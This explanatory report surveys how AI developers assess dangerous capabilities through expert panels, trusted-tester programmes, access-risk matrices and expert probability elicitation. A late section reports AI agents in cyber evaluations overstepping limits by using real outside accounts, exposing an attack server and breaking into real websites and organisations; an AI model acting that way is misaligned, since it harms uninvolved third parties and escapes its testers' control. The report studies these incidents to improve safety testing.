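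OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios, from beginning to end, on helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. In surveys, the experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave real assistance with a step and where it only summarised the subject. For example, advising a beginner to keep equipment sterile is general textbook knowledge, while examining her spoiled sample and identifying which step went wrong is real assistance.

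OpenAI had already concluded from its own tests that the models might help novices considerably, and it wanted the panel to examine that claim under conditions closer to real work. Letting the experts choose their own scenarios also allowed them to include steps that OpenAI had not considered. But when two experts use different scenarios, it is hard to tell whether a difference between the scores they give comes from the model, the task or the expert.

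Methodology review suits experiments that outsiders could not realistically run, such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss. OpenAI wanted to know whether a retrained version could reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. High is the level below "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. An ordinary outside test would have shown only what the model could do as released. OpenAI gave outside assessors records from its evaluations and details of how it had retrained the model, and they returned structured recommendations.

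A review is a good check on an experiment because the reviewer can notice that the retraining stopped too early or that a test was too easy. But reviewers depend on the records they receive and can't stumble on a surprising answer as someone using the model might, so a review is a poor way to discover new risks.

OpenAI also commissions independent evaluations, in which outside organisations test a model using their own methods. For GPT-5, these covered the model's ability to plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks and complete long tasks without help, and its tendency to deceive people. Other developers do the same. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos 5.2 model tested by the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

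### What did experts report in 2026?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results from expert teams. Much of this work concerns the boundary between CB-1 capabilities, which could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capabilities, which could help someone make a new kind. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as CB-1, so the question for each new model is whether it has reached CB-2.

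For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic recruited six biologists with doctorates and paired each with a specialist in language models. Some of the biologists were experts in plant diseases, and the others were general microbiologists. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes the exercise, in which each team had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5 on defending a crop against a pathogen. The pairing was a good idea, because a biologist with little skill at using chatbots might otherwise underestimate the model's ability in biology.

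Every team in this exercise used the same model, so Anthropic could compare specialists with generalists to see whether the model makes up for a lack of specialist knowledge. If it does, many more people could carry out a difficult project. But the exercise could not show how any team would have done without the model, and with only six teams, one unusually good biologist could change the result.

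The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Each had 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours, and graders then marked the teams' reports. The main results were:

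- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said that they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario.
- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to produce the same reports without Mythos 5.2. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the estimate had been 8.4 days.
- No report, with this model or earlier ones, had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
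- A team with expertise in bacteriophages wrote the report with the highest overall score.

The participants, who found the model indispensable, and the graders, who did not think the plans would work, are probably both right. A model that reads and summarises hundreds of papers in an afternoon makes it possible to write a long report in two days, but the report may still contain a bad plan. Anthropic's explanation is similar. It found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but said that the model cited papers with little bearing on the problem and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. The teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so their plans might have received higher marks if these had worked more smoothly.

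These weaknesses seem to have influenced Anthropic's decisions considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limited Mythos 5.1's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as two of its other recent models.

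Anthropic also uses evidence other than expert judgement. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests in the section on biological risk. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rested on the model's failures in exercises with people. The reviewers write that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The later exercise, with 16 participants per scenario, looks better, but if Anthropic again paired biologists with AI specialists, only half of the participants knew the biology.

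thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wants to know what higher number would have led to a different decision. This is a fair objection. The feasibility scores would be much more useful if Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, two reports above 6 would count as evidence of CB-2. Without such a rule, scores can rise a little with each model and never force a decision. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in time.

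OpenAI put more weight on fixed thresholds when it classified GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae reports that, with refusals counted as correct answers, the model exceeded the threshold for High capability in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in that category. The model scored 85% on the test developed with Gryphon Scientific, where the threshold was 80%. Such comparisons are easy to check, but OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine whether the model could help cause biological harm. Expert panels can examine something close to the real task, but their scores are harder to interpret.

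Google's reporting on its Gemini 4 Argon model gives readers less useful information on this point, despite a safety report of 217 pages. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the shorter model card states that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That is hard to assess without knowing what would have made the model fail. Thezvi also writes that he often could not tell what the scores in the longer report meant.

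### What can a small panel show without a comparison group?

A single expert can prove that a model has a capability. If one virologist gets a correct and complete answer to a dangerous question, the model can give that answer, even if nine colleagues tried and failed. Small panels are therefore well suited to discovering risks. They can also explain how a model fails, as Anthropic's teams did when they noticed that the model was poor at judging what was new.

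It is much harder for a small panel to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose that one expert in five would think of the approach that gets dangerous help out of a model. If the experts work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

0.8ⁿ

If each expert independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular capability, three experts, the number who gave chemical-weapons feedback on Mythos 5.1, have about a 51% chance of missing it. With eight experts the chance is 17%, and the developer would need 14 to bring it below 5%. The developer would need more if the experts trained in the same laboratories and tend to think alike. This matters particularly for Anthropic's decisions, because concluding that a model is below CB-2 means concluding that there are things it cannot do.

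Adding more experts does not solve the other problem, which is that measuring uplift requires a comparison between working with the model and working without it. The participants who said they could not have finished without Mythos 5.2 had not tried to, so they were guessing, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would take with a tool they did not use. The graders' estimate of 15 working days was also a guess, although the model had not helped them personally, so they had no such experience to be impressed by.

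The same applies to OpenAI's panel, whose members had to imagine how a novice would perform. An expert may correct the model's small mistakes without noticing them, and so overrate advice that would mislead a beginner. She may also underrate advice by dismissing as obvious the one remark that a beginner needed. Developers could get some evidence by letting a few beginners attempt a harmless version of the task while the expert watches.

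A control group lets evaluators measure how much a model helps experts instead of guessing. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, biologists with GPT-4 and the internet scored only 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy than biologists with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant with 50 experts. Without the internet-only group, evaluators might have credited GPT-4 with information the biologists already knew or could have looked up. Even with a control group, though, a small study gives imprecise results. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, also found no significant difference between biologists using Claude and others using web search, but only ten people had used Claude.

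Developers can get part of the benefit by comparing models. The rise from 8.4 to 15 working days is more informative than either figure alone, provided that the graders, tasks and teams were similar. Even then, the estimate reflects quality as well as speed. It rises when the model helps people write better reports in the same 16 hours, because a better report takes longer to reproduce.

A developer could improve such comparisons at little extra cost. For Heron, it could invite 16 virologists and give half of them Heron and the other half its predecessor, without telling them which. Graders would mark the reports without knowing which model had helped. If the reports written with Heron scored two points higher on average, the developer would have a reason to worry that did not depend on anyone's guess about how they would have done without AI. With only eight people in each group, however,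 ordinary differences between virologists could easily hide a smaller improvement.

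## How do trusted-tester programmes work, and what do they reveal?

A virologist on an expert panel spends a day or two with a new model, working on a task that the developer thinks might be dangerous. A trusted tester may use the model for weeks and mostly chooses her own tasks, so the developer can learn about ordinary use before releasing the model to the public. Developers also grant early access for reasons that have little to do with finding risks, such as improving a product. In 2026 some gave security teams early access to powerful models so that the teams could fix their software before attackers had similar models. A programme that serves one of these purposes well may produce very little evidence that is useful for another.

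### Running a programme

The developer first decides whom to admit. Fortune (2023) reports that Google hand-picked the first outside users of its chatbot Bard. Anthropic is stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation must meet the company's security requirements before it gets access. This is sensible, because a careless partner could let somebody else use the model.

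Testers then accept terms of use. OpenAI wrote a detailed set for GPT-2, an early language model that continued whatever text a user typed in. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, summarise what each outside research group agreed to:

- It could use the model only for purposes listed in its own agreement, and could not sell the results or pass the model on.
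- It sent OpenAI an update every four weeks and a written report at the end.
- It showed OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.
- Its access ended automatically when the evaluation period did.
- It accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's own liability was very limited.

The last term looks harsh. A small university department might well refuse it, and OpenAI would then lose whatever the department could have found.

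Usage limits restrict the damage a dishonest tester can do. During the closed test of DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI filtered prompts and uploaded pictures and limited how many images testers could make, according to The Decoder. But a tester who can make only a few dozen images a day is less likely to run into a rare fault.

A log of prompts and answers helps staff investigate complaints and notice misuse that nobody reports. Some organisations can't agree to logging because their prompts contain patients' records or unpublished code. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining data. Staff presumably can't then search old conversations when they learn of a new kind of problem.

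Testers also need an easy way to report faults. Suppose a clerk at the hospital testing Heron asks it to move an appointment, and it writes to the wrong patient. If reporting this means filling in a long form, she will probably correct the mistake and carry on without reporting it. A button that sends the conversation to the developer is much better, provided she can add a sentence about what she wanted. Otherwise the developer won't know which patient she meant.

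The developer fixes what it can and then admits more people. In May 2022 OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2, and it hoped to speed up as it gained confidence in its safeguards (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Admitting people in stages limits the harm from any problem that earlier testers missed, but it achieves little if the developer expands access on schedule regardless of what testers report.

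### GPT-2's nine-month release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It published the rest in May, August and November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes this as a staged release, in which a developer publishes gradually and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms.

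OpenAI worked with four research organisations that were studying GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs, then asked people whether the results were credible. Readers found the best samples from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two largest versions, which was similar to the figure for real *Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked samples, the two largest versions differed less in credibility than the middle two did. This was some evidence that releasing the largest version would add less danger than releasing the second-largest. Many readers also noticed mistakes in the stories and explained them away.

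The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model picked up each ideology fairly quickly. The extra training also made the model's text much harder to detect with GROVER, another model, which its makers had used to recognise machine-written news.

OpenAI itself watched forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early interest to press coverage and admit that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

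The aim was to find risks and give other people time to prepare. The published findings are unusually full, probably in part because every partner was a research group with its own question and a duty to report. However, a delay helps only while nobody else can build the same thing. Before OpenAI had finished, a student in Munich and a group at Brown University had each reproduced GPT-2. The student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released its model, partly to prove that others could do it.

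### DALL-E 2, Bard and the safety researchers

An article in the AI Incident Database reports that 23 outside researchers red-teamed DALL-E 2 for OpenAI in February 2022, and that one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and about 400 people had access at first.

OpenAI used the preview both to find risks and to improve the product. Early users flagged sensitive and biased images, which helped OpenAI design and check a fix. After the fix, when someone asked for "a firefighter" without mentioning race or gender, the system produced a more varied set of people. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. During the same months OpenAI blocked uploads of realistic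 faces and made its filters more accurate. It opened a beta version in July.

In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced on 6 February that trusted testers would get Bard some weeks before the public. According to BGR's *Google Is Inviting Pixel Superfans To Test Its Bard AI Early*, Google then invited some of its Pixel Superfans, a community of people keen on its phones, to try the chatbot and give feedback to improve it. On 21 March Google opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Its main purpose in the testing seems to have been to refine the product, and it does not appear to have published a list of the risks these testers found. Weidinger and colleagues do give risk as a reason for such programmes at Google. They write that gradual launches with trusted testers help the company track use, abuse and impact, and that the company may run tests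 for a particular country or language before entering a new market.

OpenAI later set up a programme purely to find risks. *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to use OpenAI's next frontier models before release, with applications open until January 2025. OpenAI wanted them to build new tests or to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, a serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. It said the programme would not replace its red teaming or formal safety tests.

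### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company's reason was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

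By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

The 10,000 flaws are in the partners' software, so they are only indirect evidence about the model, but they suggest how much an attacker with the same access might find. Anthropic also reports from the programme that the bottleneck for defenders has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing those the model finds. An expert might have predicted this shift in an interview, but could hardly have said how large the backlog would be. The delay matters for the threat model because an attacker can use a flaw at any time between its discovery and its repair.

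Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. It also admitted that it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer. Restricting access was thus a substitute for those safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the restriction continued with Mythos 5.1, which only a small set of vetted organisations could use when the company introduced it.

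OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how the scheme vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive versions of OpenAI's models for defensive work. People in such schemes are mostly customers using the model for their own work. They will complain about a bad repair, but they have no particular reason to check whether the model would also help a fraudster.

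### What use reveals

Expert interviews are good at identifying dramatic threats, because specialists in fields such as bioweapons are invited to discuss them. Users mostly encounter more ordinary problems, such as a model misreading a table, leaving a condition out of a summary, or drawing every firefighter as a man. Each mistake does little harm, but a popular product can repeat it thousands of times a day.

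Short tests can also miss problems that develop over long conversations. Imagine that the hospital clerk keeps one conversation with Heron open all day. By the afternoon she has mentioned 40 patients, and Heron starts to attribute one man's allergies to another. This error would not show up if an expert asked ten separate questions, or in a benchmark that starts afresh for each task.

People also find uses that the developer did not plan for. OpenAI's published concerns about GPT-2 focused mostly on deceptive text. Within months, people were using the model to complete code, correct grammar, run games and answer medical questions. The medical system's creator meant it only as a demonstration, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model's biases matter especially in medicine. A developer that sees such a use early can test how the model performs in it, or forbid it in the terms of use.

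Finally, early use can show how often problems occur. Jang reports that early users of DALL-E 2 had made more than three million images by mid-May 2022. OpenAI's system flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or shared images. Even if people had downloaded or shared all three million, there would have been at most 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations.

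Interviews could not have supplied these figures, but the figures are a poor guide to how the public would behave. They leave out violations the system failed to flag, and the users knew OpenAI had chosen them and was watching. OpenAI had also asked them not to share realistic images with faces, which removed one of the more likely problems.

### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose that a model fails in a certain way in a share *p* of conversations, and that testers hold *n* conversations that do not influence one another. As with a small panel of experts, the chance that all of them miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the testers see it at least once with probability

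1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table compares two sizes of test with a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations | Chance of seeing it in 20,000 conversations | Failures per day after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 86% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 18% | 1,000 |
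| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 100 |

A developer that runs 1,000 test conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about 10,000 times a day.

The same formula shows why a test with no failures is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. If testers hold *n* conversations and see no failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 20,000 conversations without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 6,700, which would still allow 15,000 failures a day across 100 million daily conversations.

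These figures are optimistic because they hold only if testers behave like the public. Google's phone enthusiasts were probably more comfortable with new technology than most people who later used Bard. Even a million conversations would not reveal Heron's trouble with changes of language if every tester wrote only in English.

Similarity also reduces the value of each extra conversation. Suppose that one person in 1,000 uses Heron in an unusual way that makes it fail in a tenth of her conversations. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. Now let 200 testers hold 100 conversations each, for a total of 20,000. The formula gives an 86% chance of seeing the failure. But if the group doesn't include an unusual user, nobody will see it, and the chance that it includes at least one is

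1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The developer would do better with 2,000 testers who hold ten conversations each. The total number of conversations is the same, but the group now has an 86% chance of including at least one unusual user. Such a user has about a 65% chance of encountering the failure in ten conversations, so the programme would have about a 73% chance of finding it.

Testers also have to report the failures they meet. If they report only one in five, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations is reported about once in 50,000, and the developer's chance of hearing about it within 20,000 conversations falls from 86% to 33%. People can't report an error they don't recognise, such as a false answer about a subject they know little about. Doubling the share of failures that people report raises the chance of hearing about one as much as doubling the number of conversations, and improving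 the reporting button is probably cheaper.

### Leaks, dangerous reports and unequal access

Every additional tester increases the chance of finding a fault, but also the chance that the model or a secret about it leaks. Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers in February 2023. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Stability AI at first ran its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days later.

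In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company said at the time that it had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems. Anthropic could at least close an account, whereas Meta could not take back the LLaMA weights. It is therefore much safer to let testers use a model over the internet than to send them the weights, though some research, such as Middlebury's further training of GPT-2, needs more access than a chat window provides.

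Testers' reports need guarding as carefully as red teamers' do, especially when they list unrepaired flaws. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic says it is working on better ways to report such flaws to the volunteers who maintain free software. For GPT-2, OpenAI relied on its right to review papers before publication. But secrecy can also keep useful tools from other researchers. To help them, OpenAI published its detector, which recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, although it knew that people could also use the detector to practise avoiding detection.

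Early access also gives insiders an advantage. The largest American bank could use Mythos Preview to search its software for flaws before most of its competitors could. Everyone who uses Linux benefits when the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, but a bank's repairs to its private code help only that bank. Governments can make access more unequal. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview in June when an American export order shut down other versions. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

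Anthropic has responded by admitting more organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to groups that secure free software. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a more thorough remedy, a neutral board that would choose the early users. The board could select a more varied group of testers, including people whose uses the developer had not considered. It could also reassure testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. The idea may not have been widely adopted because developers would have to let outsiders decide who sees their most valuable product.

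### RUSI's access and risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, about what could go wrong when a developer gives outside evaluators access to a model whose weights it keeps private. They sort access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information or the ability to train it further. White-box access covers everything, including weights and training data.

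The matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker considerably without being the main route, and "low" means that it contributes little. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
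|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Seeing test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

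Most trusted testers have only the access in the top row. Hurel and colleagues consider it one of the least risky kinds of access overall, but not harmless. Anyone who can type a question can try to get round the safeguards, or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

To use the matrix, a developer would find the row for the access it plans to give and choose protections for the highest ratings. Hurel and colleagues suggest passwords that expire automatically when a test ends, reviewing unusual patterns of questions, and secure environments from which nobody can copy the weights. They also recommend contracts that require evaluators to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. The LLaMA leak is a good argument for secure environments, and the contractor's part in the Mythos case is a good argument for checking everyone who can reach the model, including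 suppliers.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They do not measure how often attacks happen, so two "high" ratings may stand for very different probabilities. The matrix also covers only the dangers of giving access. A developer that relied on it alone could conclude that giving as little access as possible is safest, and its testers would then find less. Hurel and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that limiting evaluators to black-box tests can lead them to misjudge why a model behaves as it does.

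### Tests that reached real systems

Hurel and colleagues focus on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and leave aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months after they published the matrix, there were two cases of models taking unauthorised actions on the real internet during outside cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) described both on 4 August.

The UK AI Security Institute asked AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) to break into three simulated networks. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. On 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the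 tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

The institute identified 19 events that went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another company. GPT-5.6 Sol had used real outside accounts and services while trying to complete the exercise. In one of its two events, it made a server with attack material reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

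Irregular, a company that tests models for cybersecurity risks, told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The name of an invented target happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests. When OpenAI published its account, the investigation was still under way and had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

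Neither organisation had leaked the model or lost a password, so better boundaries would have helped where the usual protections would not. Some boundaries are very easy to set. For example, the internet's naming system reserves endings such as ".test" for experiments, so an invented target with such a name can't belong to anyone. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it permits internet access or weaker safeguards, what should stop a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident. It did not propose to end such tests, which seems right, since a developer that never tests a model's full hacking ability will learn about it from someone else.

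In similar incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations on separate occasions during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case. Anthropic had missed this one when it investigated its tests in July, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Any count of such incidents is therefore a minimum, and its accuracy depends on whether the testers kept complete logs and whether someone searched them properly.

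## How are expert judgements turned into numbers?

Developers can use counts of past incidents to estimate risk, even if the counts are incomplete. But some of the harms that worry developers most, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help, have no past cases to count. Developers still have to decide which safeguards to pay for and whether to release the model, so they ask experts to estimate how likely these harms are.

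In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) prefer numbers to words such as "likely" or "severe" because numbers are easier to prove wrong. Almost any result fits a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly", but if experts predict a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, the discrepancy has to be explained.

Experiments can't fully replace these estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out that an uplift study can test only existing models, and that nobody can run a realistic one on a state's best hackers. The nuclear industry has long relied on expert estimates for similar reasons.

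### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know how many criminal groups would use a voice-copying model against small firms in its first year. In a Delphi study, the experts would write down their answers and reasons, read each other's anonymously, and then revise their own, sometimes more than once.

Anonymity lets a junior investigator contradict a well-known professor, and lets the professor change his mind without losing face. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who used the method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that the rounds clear up misunderstandings. If one expert counted groups worldwide and another counted only those in Britain, they can see the difference in their reasons and correct it in the next round. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real. But people may also move towards the middle because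 it feels safe, so a narrow spread in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. Each expert investigates the question and makes a first estimate alone, discusses the group's answers with the others, and then makes a second estimate alone. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree on a figure.

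For each quantity, IDEA asks four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The last question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts first choose a range and then say how confident they are in it, instead of trying to produce a range to match a confidence level set for them.

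The drawback is that one expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 90%, so the organiser has to rescale them before comparing them. Imagine an expert who gives a lowest value of 5 groups, a highest of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the organiser stretches each side by 80/60:

lower limit = 10 − (10 − 5) × 80/60 ≈ 3.3

upper limit = 10 + (20 − 10) × 80/60 ≈ 23.3

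This calculation is convenient but crude, and it can give impossible results. If an expert puts the chance of an attack at 1%, with a lowest value of 0.2% and 50% confidence, it gives a lower limit of −0.28%. Fitting a curve that can't go below zero avoids the problem but requires assuming a shape for the expert's uncertainty.

### Three ways to combine three answers

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of some attack at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is 3.7%. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The organiser multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability, which gives about 1.03%.

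The methods react differently when one expert changes an answer:

| Method | 0.1%, 1%, 10% | Highest answer becomes 20% | Lowest answer becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 3.7% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | 1.34% | 0.22% |

A developer that had promised to delay a release if the risk exceeded 2% would delay it if it used the mean of the three experts' answers, but not if it used either of the other two methods. The developer should therefore choose a method before it sees the answers.

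The mean makes sense if the developer thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the overall probability is 3.7%. The median protects better against a careless answer, but it also ignores a lone expert who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity and are often wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It is very sensitive to low answers, and a single expert who says "zero" brings the result to zero, which seems a serious defect when the harm is catastrophic.

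### Weighting experts by their record

All three methods treat the best and worst experts alike. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. If the three experts above received weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted mean would be about 1.4%. With the weights reversed, it would be 6.3%. The scoring has to reward ranges for being narrow as well as for containing the right answer, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving very wide ranges for every question.

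Test questions are useful only if they resemble the real question, and for AI misuse such questions are scarce. A security expert who correctly answers a test question about how much ransomware gangs collected in a given year may still be poor at judging how much a model that doesn't exist yet would help a gang. Questions about the results of published uplift studies would be more relevant, but there are few such studies, and the experts may already have read them.

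Developers have some unpublished studies, which would make better test questions. A developer could ask its panel to predict a trial's result before announcing it. Murray and colleagues hope to test their own estimates in a similar way, by registering predictions before others run uplift studies in cybersecurity.

### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

The two papers by Murray and his co-authors come from a project at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They describe the most detailed attempt covered here to turn expert opinion about AI-assisted cyberattacks into an amount of money. The team modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect on one, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its data, locks its files and demands a ransom.

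For each kind of attack, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so victims lose $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only a quarter, the total would rise to about $49 million.

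The team then divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and moving from one computer to another. Experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one has worked, and the model multiplies these chances. If a step can succeed in either of two ways, the model combines them differently. A group with a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw has a chance of

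1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

if it can try both and the two are independent. Leaving out a route therefore makes the estimate too low.

The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, drawing on police reports, security companies' data and past cases. An expert reviewed each baseline model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is a good test that other developers could copy, although it involved only one person.

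### Fifty estimates per expert

The experts then estimated how AI would change the factors. "A more capable model" is too vague, so the team used benchmark tasks to represent levels of capability. It took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each task, experts imagined a model that could reliably solve it and anything easier, but would usually fail at anything harder. They estimated, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model would get into the company's network.

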